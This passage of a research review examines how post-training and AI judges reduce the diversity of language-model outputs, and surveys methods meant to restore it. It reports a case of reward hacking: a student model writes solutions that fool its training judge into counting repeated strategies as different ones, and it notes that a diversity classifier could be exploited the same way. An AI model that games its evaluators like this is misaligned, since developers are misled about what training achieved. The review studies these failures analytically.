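| Same favorite (A), other four probabilities reversed | 2.93 | 1.86 | 1.12 |
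| All five answers equally likely | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| Exact reverse of the student's | 4.96 | 4.15 | 1.62 |

Each entry is the effective number of answers, which starts at 4.28. With k = 1, an identical judge reduces this number by about 30%, while a judge with the reverse preferences makes the five answers almost equally likely. Real judges probably lie between these extremes. At higher values of k, even the reversed judge narrows the student's distribution, because it shifts past an even spread and concentrates on the answer the judge prefers most.

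In the second row, the judge and the student disagree about four of the five answers, but both give A 40% of the time, and the student loses as much diversity as it would with an identical judge. If models from different families share a favorite answer, replacing the judge with one from another family may not change this loss.

These studies don't give a value of k for AI judges. For 100-token answers, the human estimate in the previous section corresponds to a k of about 0.06 at β = 0.1 and 5.7 at β = 0.001. A power of 1 is therefore only an illustration, and the strength of the KL penalty may matter more than the choice of judge.

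The measured self-preference and family bias can't be used directly in this formula either, because a bonus that the judge adds equally to all of the student's answers cancels when DPO or GRPO compares those answers with each other. The bias makes the student's outputs less diverse only if the judge favors some of its answers over others. A judge that prefers familiar text would do this, because some of the student's answers are more familiar to it than others.

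The bonus doesn't cancel if the candidate answers come from several models, as they do in UltraFeedback. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, answers got 55.1% support on average from a judge of the same family and 48.3% from other judges. If DPO fitted those shares exactly at β = 0.1, training on the same-family judge's preferences would multiply the odds of its family's answers by nearly eight, while training on the other judges' preferences would roughly halve those odds. The student would then lose some of the variety the developer gained by collecting answers from different models.

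### Strategy and phrasing in mathematics

Lee, Kim and colleagues come closest to testing the effect directly in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). They asked whether models still find different ways to solve a maths problem after reinforcement learning, and whether an AI judge can reward them for doing so.

Two solutions count as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Annotators, two per pair, applied this definition to 80 pairs of correct solutions and agreed on 80% of them. A GPT-5.2 judge matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. Measures based on word pairs or embeddings were much less reliable. On these measures, light rewording pushed two solutions with the same approach further apart than two solutions with different approaches.

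Lee and colleagues then measured the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, this average fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after ordinary GRPO training. They also tried DIVER, a method that adds a reward for variety. The average ended at 1.52 with a version that rewards different wording and at 1.88 with one that rewards different equations. DIVER kept wording and equations varied, but about 81% of the late gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

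Next, they rewarded different approaches directly. A larger Qwen model sorted each problem's correct solutions by approach, and each solution earned a diversity reward of 1/√n, where n was the number of solutions in its group. Rare approaches therefore earned more. The GPT judge took no part in training and measured the results independently:

| Qwen2.5-3B | Approaches found by the training judge (Qwen) | Approaches found by the held-out judge (GPT) |
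| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| After GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| After training with the diversity reward | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Diversity was 18% lower than the base model's according to the training judge and 38% lower according to the held-out judge. Some of that fall also occurs without a diversity reward. The number of approaches was 3% lower than after GRPO by the training judge's count and 20% lower by the held-out judge's. Two other reward formulas gave a similar result, and all three led to slightly higher single-attempt accuracy than GRPO.

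The student had apparently learned to write solutions that followed the same strategy but that the Qwen judge sorted into different groups. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 in place of the GPT judge and reached the same conclusions, so the result doesn't depend on one held-out judge.

The experiment does not clearly show that similarity caused the failure. The student and the training judge were both Qwen models, but a student may learn to exploit any fixed judge, related or not. Researchers could test this by training one copy of the student with a related judge and another with an unrelated judge, then using a third judge to evaluate both copies. The experiment also used only one size of student.

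### Reasons for doubt

As with typicality bias, the familiar answers may simply be better, in which case a student that gives more of them loses only diversity that it should lose. Awuni and colleagues cite work in which, on tasks with checkable answers, some self-preference was for answers that were in fact better. Their data offer some evidence against this explanation for family bias. When they added human verdicts to the regression, the effect of family membership barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382. But the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so these verdicts are a noisy measure of quality.

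Judges also don't always prefer text they find predictable, as the short-story experiment showed. A developer who checks only whether a judge favors familiar text could miss a strong preference for something else, such as short sentences. Any consistent preference among good answers can make a student's outputs less varied.

The argument for using a judge from a different family is also weaker than it looks. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a random digit, with 100 different openings for each answer. The base models' choices varied greatly with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, each model gave almost the same distribution whatever the opening, and this distribution closely matched one that the base model had produced for some opening. They report that a distribution from one model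 family could also predict the distribution the other would settle on.

They describe the two families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, as independent. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both and post-trained OLMo 2 with a version of the Tülu 3 recipe, so shared fine-tuning data could explain some of the match. "Artificial Hivemind" found high similarity between answers from unrelated developers' models, which is better evidence that families converge. Goel and colleagues also found that the errors of more capable models overlap more, which would make it harder to find a strong judge that makes different errors from the student.

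Judges from different families can share some preferences and differ on others. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared the preferences of researchers and four judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. All four judges also favored content that the other answer lacked more strongly than the researchers did. But the judges differed on length and on the number of citations. Combining them could cancel out their differences but not the preferences they share.

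### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members' errors differ. If nine judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as 1.8 independent judges would. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli (2026) for evidence that correlated errors reduce the effective size of panels.

The same holds for diversity. Suppose training uses the average of two judges' scores for the five answers at k = 1. If one judge shares the student's preferences and the other reverses them, their scores nearly cancel and the student keeps 4.22 effective answers. If the second judge instead shares the student's favorite and reverses the rest, the student keeps only 2.96, about the same as with either judge alone.

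Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of judges balanced across four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and 18.5% of outcomes changed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using judges from several families when no human ratings are available. This is sensible for comparing models, but it can't remove a preference that all the families share.

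Averaging the rewards from several judges may work no better than using the best judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The student scored 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge, 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 0.307 with the average of the two. When training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from a panel of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini that also gave more weight to the more confident judge.

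However, the best panel included GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the HealthBench answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with fixed answers, the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.412 to 0.406. Liu and colleagues measured quality, not diversity. If judges disagree most about unusual answers, ignoring disagreements could even reduce diversity, because training would never reinforce a good answer that only one judge recognised.

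### Checking a judge

None of these studies identifies a level of similarity below which a judge is safe. Goel and colleagues found that bias increases gradually with similarity, with no clear starting point. Yang and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.08 to separate large self-preference from noise, but it doesn't measure how similar two models are. The formula for p∗ suggests that no single threshold exists, because the loss also depends on β.

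A developer can instead measure whether a particular judge prefers answers that the student is already likely to produce. Before training, the developer samples several answers per prompt from the student and sorts them into groups of equal quality. A program or human raters should do the sorting where possible, since another AI judge may have the same bias. The developer then tests whether, within each group, the judge gives higher scores to answers with a higher log-probability under the student.

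How much diversity the student stands to lose depends on the slope of the relationship, while the correlation measures how consistent the relationship is. If the judge's reward rises by 0.02 for each nat of log-probability and β is 0.1, training raises the student's probabilities to the power 1.2, and the number of effective answers in the five-answer example falls from 4.28 to 4.02. With the same slope and β = 0.01, the power is 3 and the number falls to 2.15. The test should use answers of similar length, because longer texts have lower probabilities. It also helps to repeat the test with the share of samples that express each idea, because a text's log-probability depends heavily on its wording.

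A second, held-out judge that supplies no rewards can measure diversity at regular intervals during training. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the training judge began to count more approaches than the held-out judge within the first few steps, so this check can give an early warning. The held-out judge should come from a different family and should not have written any of the student's training text. A small set of human labels can show whether it detects the differences that matter.

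Both judges should evaluate each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability p each time, its verdict reverses between the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. Awuni and colleagues point out that a reversal rate above 50% means the order itself is influencing the verdicts. A developer who repeatedly uses the held-out judge to choose between checkpoints also starts to select for that judge's preferences, so the final comparison needs human labels or a judge that hasn't been used before.

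## How much diversity each training stage removes

A released model has usually gone through several successive training steps of this kind, so measuring how much diversity each one removes requires checkpoints from between the steps. Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity from the base model to the finished models using 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries, maths and code to short stories and contested questions.

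### Three routes from one base model

The Think models are fine-tuned on two teachers' reasoning traces, then trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models start from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and go through the same three stages with broader data. The six RL-Zero models skip fine-tuning and DPO and are trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their rewards differ by model and include rewards for correct maths answers, working code and following formatting rules.

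The main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of the answers to a prompt. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before computing it. The table gives each stage's change in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
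| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model are worth about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished model about 1.8.

The 38-point loss for Instruct is measured from the base model, but Instruct's fine-tuning started from a model that had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Fine-tuning raised that to 62%, and diversity increased on 13 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader data, but they acknowledge that retraining a narrow model may itself have an effect.

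DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining diversity from Instruct than from Think, more than a third compared with about a tenth. Within the Instruct line, DPO tended to remove the most diversity on tasks where fine-tuning had left the most. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning removed 8 points and DPO removed 48, while on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, fine-tuning removed 61 and DPO removed 2. The two losses have a correlation of −0.75 across the 15 tasks, but part of this is automatic because both depend on the checkpoint between the two stages. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is an exception, as DPO raised diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

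The order of the training stages affects how much of the diversity loss is attributed to each. If two stages would each reduce a model's diversity to the same low level, whichever comes first accounts for nearly all the loss.

Think may have lost little diversity during DPO because it had little left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues give a more specific reason. They argue that when a model is already narrow, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so the reward gap between them is small and the updates are weak. But the DPO loss function doesn't work this way. At the start of DPO the model is identical to its reference, so the implied reward gap is zero for every pair, however narrow the model is. A smaller gap also gives a pair more weight in the update.

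### What reinforcement learning alone preserved

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because this training changed the model so little. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of problems right on the first attempt and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, while the finished Think model got 93% and Instruct got 80%. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's short stories to the base model's only about half the time. It preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories 97% of the time, but these models had only 37% of the base model's diversity on that task.

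The type of reward also seemed to affect diversity. Models trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those trained with code rewards kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. But much of the difference comes from one task, predicting the output of a program, on which the instruction-following model's responses were twice as varied as the base model's. Without that task, the gap is about 5 percentage points.

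### Different words for the same story

On the story task, the adjusted distinct-n score, which measures diversity of wording, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the embedding distance, which measures diversity of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses varied wording for much the same content. The fall in embedding distance supports this, but the wording score may have risen because the base model repeated itself more. Repetition within each answer lowers a score that pools all the answers, and Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) observed in *Mind the Gap* that base models often get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a story.

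On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's embedding diversity. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The metric doesn't show whether the contradictions come from different points of view or from incoherence.

### Answering without a reasoning trace

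A Think model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer, and the trace might lead all 16 samples to similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty trace at the start of each reply, so that the model had to answer immediately. On 12 of the 15 tasks, the finished model's embedding distance changed by less than 0.06. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on a set of geometry problems. They conclude that training has built the low diversity into the model's weights and that skipping the trace does not restore it.

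Their own figures for summaries don't support "never":

| Summarisation task | Diversity with trace | Diversity without trace | Base model | Judged win rate with and without trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 38%, 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 98%, 50% |
| XSum | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 96%, 74% |

On all three tasks, diversity roughly doubled, but quality measured against the reference summaries fell sharply. Much of the new variety may therefore be among bad summaries, which would weaken the main conclusion without overturning it. The study did not measure diversity among good summaries alone, so it can't confirm this. The test also puts the model in a situation it was not trained for.

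### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once over all answers and once over the correct ones. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

(fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers)

If training only removed wrong answers, the share would be zero. They report a share of 83% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting rules, 57% to 64% on the three maths sets, 38% on the programming set MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming set. The shares can be recomputed from their figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model:

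| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share that is narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

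The largest disagreement is on MBPP, where the recomputed share is 62% but the text gives 38%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the paper has probably swapped the two parts. The finished Think model has similar shares, with 65% on MBPP, about 70% on the maths sets and 95% on IFEval. Most of the measured diversity loss on these five tasks was therefore among correct answers. A separate comparison of program structure supports this for MBPP, where the average structural distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

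The HumanEval figure is much less reliable because only about 42 of the base model's 2,624 programs (1.6%) were correct, which leaves very little to compare the trained models with. The base model succeeded in 24% of its attempts on MBPP, which suggests that many of its HumanEval failures were due to formatting.

A milder version of this problem affects every task. Diversity among correct answers can be measured only on problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. A weak model's figure therefore comes mostly from easy problems, while a strong model's also includes harder ones. Think's correct answers were more varied on geometry (0.091) than on the easier GSM8K (0.050). If harder problems generally allow more varied solutions, the calculation understates how much training narrowed the answers to any given problem.

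### What narrowing does to majority voting

On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers. However, Think could gain at most 7 points, and a single Think answer was more accurate than the base model's 16-answer vote. For every model they tested, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 94% to 97% of problems, so the loss of diversity did little harm to coverage on this task.

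HumanEval gives a better sign that Think's outputs are less diverse than Instruct's. Think scored higher than Instruct on a single attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 attempts (95.7% to 98.2%). The gap at 16 attempts is about four problems.

### What the design can show about teachers and judges

Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and did not vary the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed. The Think and Instruct lines differ in much more than the number of teachers. Instruct's data include examples of calling external functions and omit the reasoning traces, and its training starts from a model that has already learned from Think's data. The 62-point loss can therefore be attributed only to fine-tuning on this particular collection of text. It is consistent with the argument that a few narrow teachers produce a narrow student, but there is no version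 of the base model trained on human answers, or on a single teacher's, to compare it with.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied the sources of synthetic training data and found that fine-tuning on text from diverse sources reduced the collapse of the model's output distribution and preserved more variety in its text. This supports using several teachers more directly than the Olmo 3 comparison does.

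There is less evidence about the effect of AI judges. Only Instruct's DPO stage used pairs judged by a GPT model, and DPO removed the most diversity there. But that stage also used more pairs (about 260,000, compared with 200,000 for Think), added multi-turn conversations, and started from a model with more varied outputs. Any of these differences could explain the larger loss. The results across tasks suggest that the starting model is the most likely explanation, because DPO used one set of pairs for the whole model but removed very different amounts of diversity from each task, depending on how much remained after fine-tuning.

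The low sampling temperature may also have exaggerated the losses. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6 but checked the effect of this choice only on the base model, where it reduced embedding diversity by 11% compared with the recommended settings. Lowering the temperature can remove a larger share of diversity from a model that is already narrow. Suppose training squares and rescales the probabilities of the five answers from the first section. At temperature 1, the effective number of answers falls from 4.28 to 3.01, a loss of 30%. At temperature 0.6, it falls from 3.41 to 1.96, a loss of 43%. The models would still rank in the same order, but the percentages in the stage table apply only to temperature 0.6.

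The study also measured only final answers, so a Think model that reaches the same answer by several routes in its traces would appear no more diverse than one that always reasons the same way. Memorisation may also have reduced diversity on six of the tasks, where between 7% and 30% of the test text also appears in the post-training data, because a model that remembers a solution tends to repeat it. Karouzos and colleagues found consistent patterns on the other nine tasks.

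All 13 checkpoints are the same size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to low-entropy fine-tuning data and reports that the loss gets worse as models grow. Larger models trained the same way may therefore lose more diversity than these did.

### Studies that blame other stages

Peeperkorn and colleagues instead found that DPO reduced diversity the most. They tested checkpoints of OLMo and OLMo 2, two earlier models from the developer of Olmo 3, on story writing. When Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on story prompts, the Think line lost 56 points at fine-tuning and 6 at DPO, and the Instruct line lost 49 and 9. Both studies took their story prompts from the same dataset, so the type of task can't explain the difference.

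The fine-tuning data might help explain how much diversity DPO removed from OLMo 2, which follows a version of the Tülu 3 recipe. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on nine tasks, including a Tülu 3 model that had been fine-tuned but not trained with DPO. With each model's normal prompt format, the Tülu 3 model's outputs were the most varied on every task. If fine-tuning left OLMo 2 similarly varied, DPO had more diversity to remove. This evidence is only suggestive, because the five models also differ in their pretraining.

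Peeperkorn and colleagues' sampling method could also hide some of the diversity lost in fine-tuning. They used 53 prompts, each with 50 stories that people had posted before language models were in wide use. For each prompt they drew 50 samples at temperature 1, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings kept base models on task but also supplied some of the variety. If fine-tuning mainly makes a model start every story in the same way, this method would miss much of the effect.

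Researchers who study reasoning more often attribute the loss of diversity to fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues did so because pass@k fell during that stage. But pass@k can stay the same while stories or summaries become more alike.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured how each step of post-training affected diversity in a series of models from a controlled setup. It found that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of whole outputs differently. Later papers have simplified this finding in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as attributing the loss of diversity to the reward step, while Yun and colleagues cite it as evidence that fine-tuning alone causes a loss. Which step is responsible may depend on which kind of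 diversity a researcher measures.

### The chat template

Yun and colleagues test whether the format of the prompt contributes to the loss of diversity. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the reply begins. Developers apply it in post-training and again when people use the model. To isolate the template's effect, they kept each model's weights fixed and gave it the same instruction with and without the template.

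They tested five models on nine tasks at temperature 1. For six of the tasks they measured the distance between embeddings of ten answers per prompt. For the other three they generated 1,024 answers to requests such as a news story or a book, then measured the entropy of the topics or titles. The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story completions, the distance between Llama 3 8B's answers doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. In an example with news headlines, the template produced mostly science stories, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics. (Some of the reported entropies are above 1, which the paper's formula for normalised entropy doesn't allow, so the embedding results are easier to interpret.)

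Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased diversity only slightly. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant increased it more, but the outputs were still clearly less varied than with the instruction alone. The entropy of the next-token distribution was also lower with the full template early in the answer, where a model settles on a topic.

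This explanation is compatible with attributing the loss of diversity to a training stage. The template's markers have no effect until a model has learned what kind of text follows them, so the template may trigger the narrow behaviour learned in post-training. Without the template, the model may revert to behaviour learned in pretraining.

Using a bare instruction restores some variety but could also make the answers worse. Yun and colleagues found that using the same format in training and in use matters for accuracy on GSM8K and IFEval. Their diversity scores include all answers, good or bad, so some of the restored variety may come from replies that miss the task.

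Peeperkorn and colleagues gave post-trained models both a chat prompt and the plain completion prompt they used for base models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the chat template from that of the changed weights. With the completion prompt, the post-trained models' outputs were already substantially less varied than those of their base models, and the chat template usually reduced the variety further.

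## Training methods that reward or restore variety

Changing the KL divergence or removing duplicate samples limits how much variety a training step takes away. Other methods make variety part of the training goal, or try to restore it after post-training has reduced it. Most of them improve the kind of variety they reward, but a model's outputs can still become less varied in ways the reward doesn't measure.

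### Diverse Preference Optimization

Developers who run DPO on a model's own samples commonly pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), keep the DPO loss but choose the pairs differently:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt from the model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model or a program.
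3. Put the answers with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how near, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Mark the rarest answer in the top group as preferred and the most common answer in the bottom group as rejected.

At ρ = 0, DivPO pairs the best answer with the worst, as ordinary DPO does. Suppose there are five good answers, A to E. A scores 1.00, the other four score 0.90, and the bad answers score between 0 and 0.20. Ordinary DPO always chooses A as the preferred answer. At ρ = 20%, all five good answers are in the top group, so DivPO chooses E, the rarest. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, uncommon words, or a rating from another language model.

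In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invented characters with a first name, a city of birth and a job, in a fixed format. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs per model and divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. The last column multiplies this back into a count:

| Training | Valid outputs | Different first names per valid output | Different first names |
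| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond Instruct | 45.5% | 30.5% | about 1,400 |
| DPO, fixed data | 99.3% | 23.0% | about 2,300 |
| DPO, fresh samples | 100.0% | 11.6% | about 1,200 |
| DivPO, fresh samples | 99.8% | 52.0% | about 5,200 |

When both methods trained on fresh samples, DivPO averaged 54.1% on diversity across names, cities and jobs, and DPO averaged 8.5%. The paper reports this as a gain of 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's score was more than six times DPO's. Average reward-model scores hardly differed. DPO on fixed data appeared to reduce diversity, but this may be an effect of the measure, since names repeat more often in a larger set of valid outputs. The paper also has no human comparison to show how many different names would be right, and Skobelev and colleagues found that models can be too varied as well as too uniform.

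Every valid character earned the same reward, so the preferred and rejected answers were both valid characters. A rare name was preferred to a common one, although neither was better. On fixed data, DPO doesn't limit how far such a consistent preference can shift the odds. With fresh samples, a rare name that becomes common starts to be rejected, which corrects the shift.

The second test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's words were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these words. The DivPO stories had only 15% more distinct words than the DPO stories, and their quality score was 2.3% lower. At ρ = 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and a 6.7% lower quality score. These counts are weak evidence of different plots, because Karouzos and colleagues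 found that wording can become more varied while the content of stories narrows.

DivPO can only choose among answers that the current model still produces. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) addresses this by also sampling from the base model. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's answers, and a filter removes any that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions before DPO begins.

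### DARLING

DARLING applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sample several answers to a prompt and use a trained classifier to group those with the same meaning. The reward is

reward(yᵢ) = quality(yᵢ) × (share of the other answers that differ from yᵢ)

In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two are unique. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its factor is 2/3, while the unique jokes have a factor of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group average of 0.75, so training makes the "bug" jokes less likely and the others more likely. Without the factor, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing. (The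 formula needs positive quality scores. With negative ones, a bad duplicate would be penalised less than a bad original.)

This reward can make rare good answers more common, which equal quality scores cannot do. With large groups and no KL penalty, training settles where quality × (1 − share) is the same for every surviving answer. If the five answers are equally good, each ends up at 20%. If A has a quality of 1 and the others 0.9, A gets 27% and the others 18% each, for an effective number of 4.94. Training on quality alone would leave only A. An answer still disappears if its quality is too low, and the cut-off is 0.75 when the other four answers have a quality of 1.

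Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. For diversity they used NoveltyBench, which counts the different answers a model gives to open-ended prompts:

| Model and training | Win rate | Different answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
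| + GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| + DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| + DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| + GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| + DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved both scores, while DivPO kept much of the variety but won less often than GRPO. DARLING appeared to do worse than GRPO only on a set of hard prompts, where the 8B model won 31.1% of the time with DARLING and 33.9% with GRPO, though the error ranges overlap.

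Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that exaggerates small, noisy differences in reward. Making the same change to ordinary GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate to 52.6%, closing more than half of the gap with DARLING. But it raised the number of different answers only to 2.28, so the diversity reward accounts for most of the added variety.

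The count of different answers isn't an independent test, however. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so a model that learned to exploit theirs might also score well on NoveltyBench without giving more varied answers. Lee and colleagues saw a student model exploit the judge that rewarded it for using different maths strategies. DARLING's maths results are better evidence because they depend only on correct final answers. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, a 4B model's pass@1 was 3.5 points higher than with GRPO, and its pass@128 was 7.6 points higher. For a 14B model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

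Li and colleagues also tried rewarding unusual four-word sequences. On maths, the model earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

### Annotation-anchored training

Annotation-anchored training tries to prevent the loss during fine-tuning, so no later reward has to undo it. Springer, Advani and colleagues describe it in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, from May 2026. Their idea is to separate the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

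P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and z is an annotation, a short list of tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" or "ACTION: departure". R is the distribution of tags and Q is the distribution of answers given the tags. Fine-tuning should improve Q, but ordinary fine-tuning also shifts R towards the topics in the fine-tuning data.

The method has three steps. For pretraining, another language model, Qwen3-30B, tags each chunk of text, and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the chunk. In fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt, tags and an answer, but the loss excludes the prompt and nearly all the tags. When the finished model is given a prompt, it writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. Suppose the model learned in pretraining to produce the tags for A to E in the proportions given in the first section, and every fine-tuning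 answer was an A. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to give only A, while anchored fine-tuning would teach it how to write a good answer but not which tags to choose.

Ignoring the loss on the tags doesn't freeze them, because the same weights produce the tags and the answers. The results suggest that some drift occurs. The figures are entropies of story attributes such as location and genre, which Qwen3-30B labelled:

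| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's main result, a sixfold reduction in diversity loss, is for the largest model. At every size, the anchored models' average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned the 2.5B model on stories with few types of character. The ordinary model's stories became similarly limited, but the anchored model's hardly changed.

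The tags have to be present in pretraining, so developers can't apply the method to an existing model. Adding them only in fine-tuning gave little more diversity than ordinary fine-tuning. Skipping the tags at generation time removed most of the benefit, and the 2.5B model's entropy dropped to 7.01. The study covers only small models and supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the tags would stay varied through DPO or reinforcement learning. Qwen3-30B wrote the tags, labelled the stories and judged their quality, which may favor the method. However, the method also produced more variety than ordinary fine-tuning on three sets of chat prompts, as measured with embeddings.

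### Rewarding variety in short stories

The most recent attempt, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, October 2026), targets specific features of stories. The method first trains a base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction, which broadens its writing but leaves it unable to follow instructions. It then adds 60% of the difference in weights between the original instruction-tuned model and its base, so that the model can follow instructions. When the full difference was added, reinforcement learning had too little room to increase variety.

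GRPO then compares ten stories per prompt. A judge model labels each story's genre (nine options), style (three) and tone (three), and lists its named people and places. The reward is highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over the options and share few names. A story gets credit for variety only if it passes at least two of three quality checks, so that the model isn't rewarded for stories that are varied but nonsensical.

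After training, ten stories from Llama 3.1 8B covered an average of 3.4 of the nine genres, up from 1.9. The number of tones covered rose from 1.8 to 2.5, and the number of styles from 1.6 to 2.4. The share of complete stories rose from 73% to 98.5%, while adherence to the prompt fell from 99.7% to 98.1%. Average embedding distance, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human-written stories on the same prompts.

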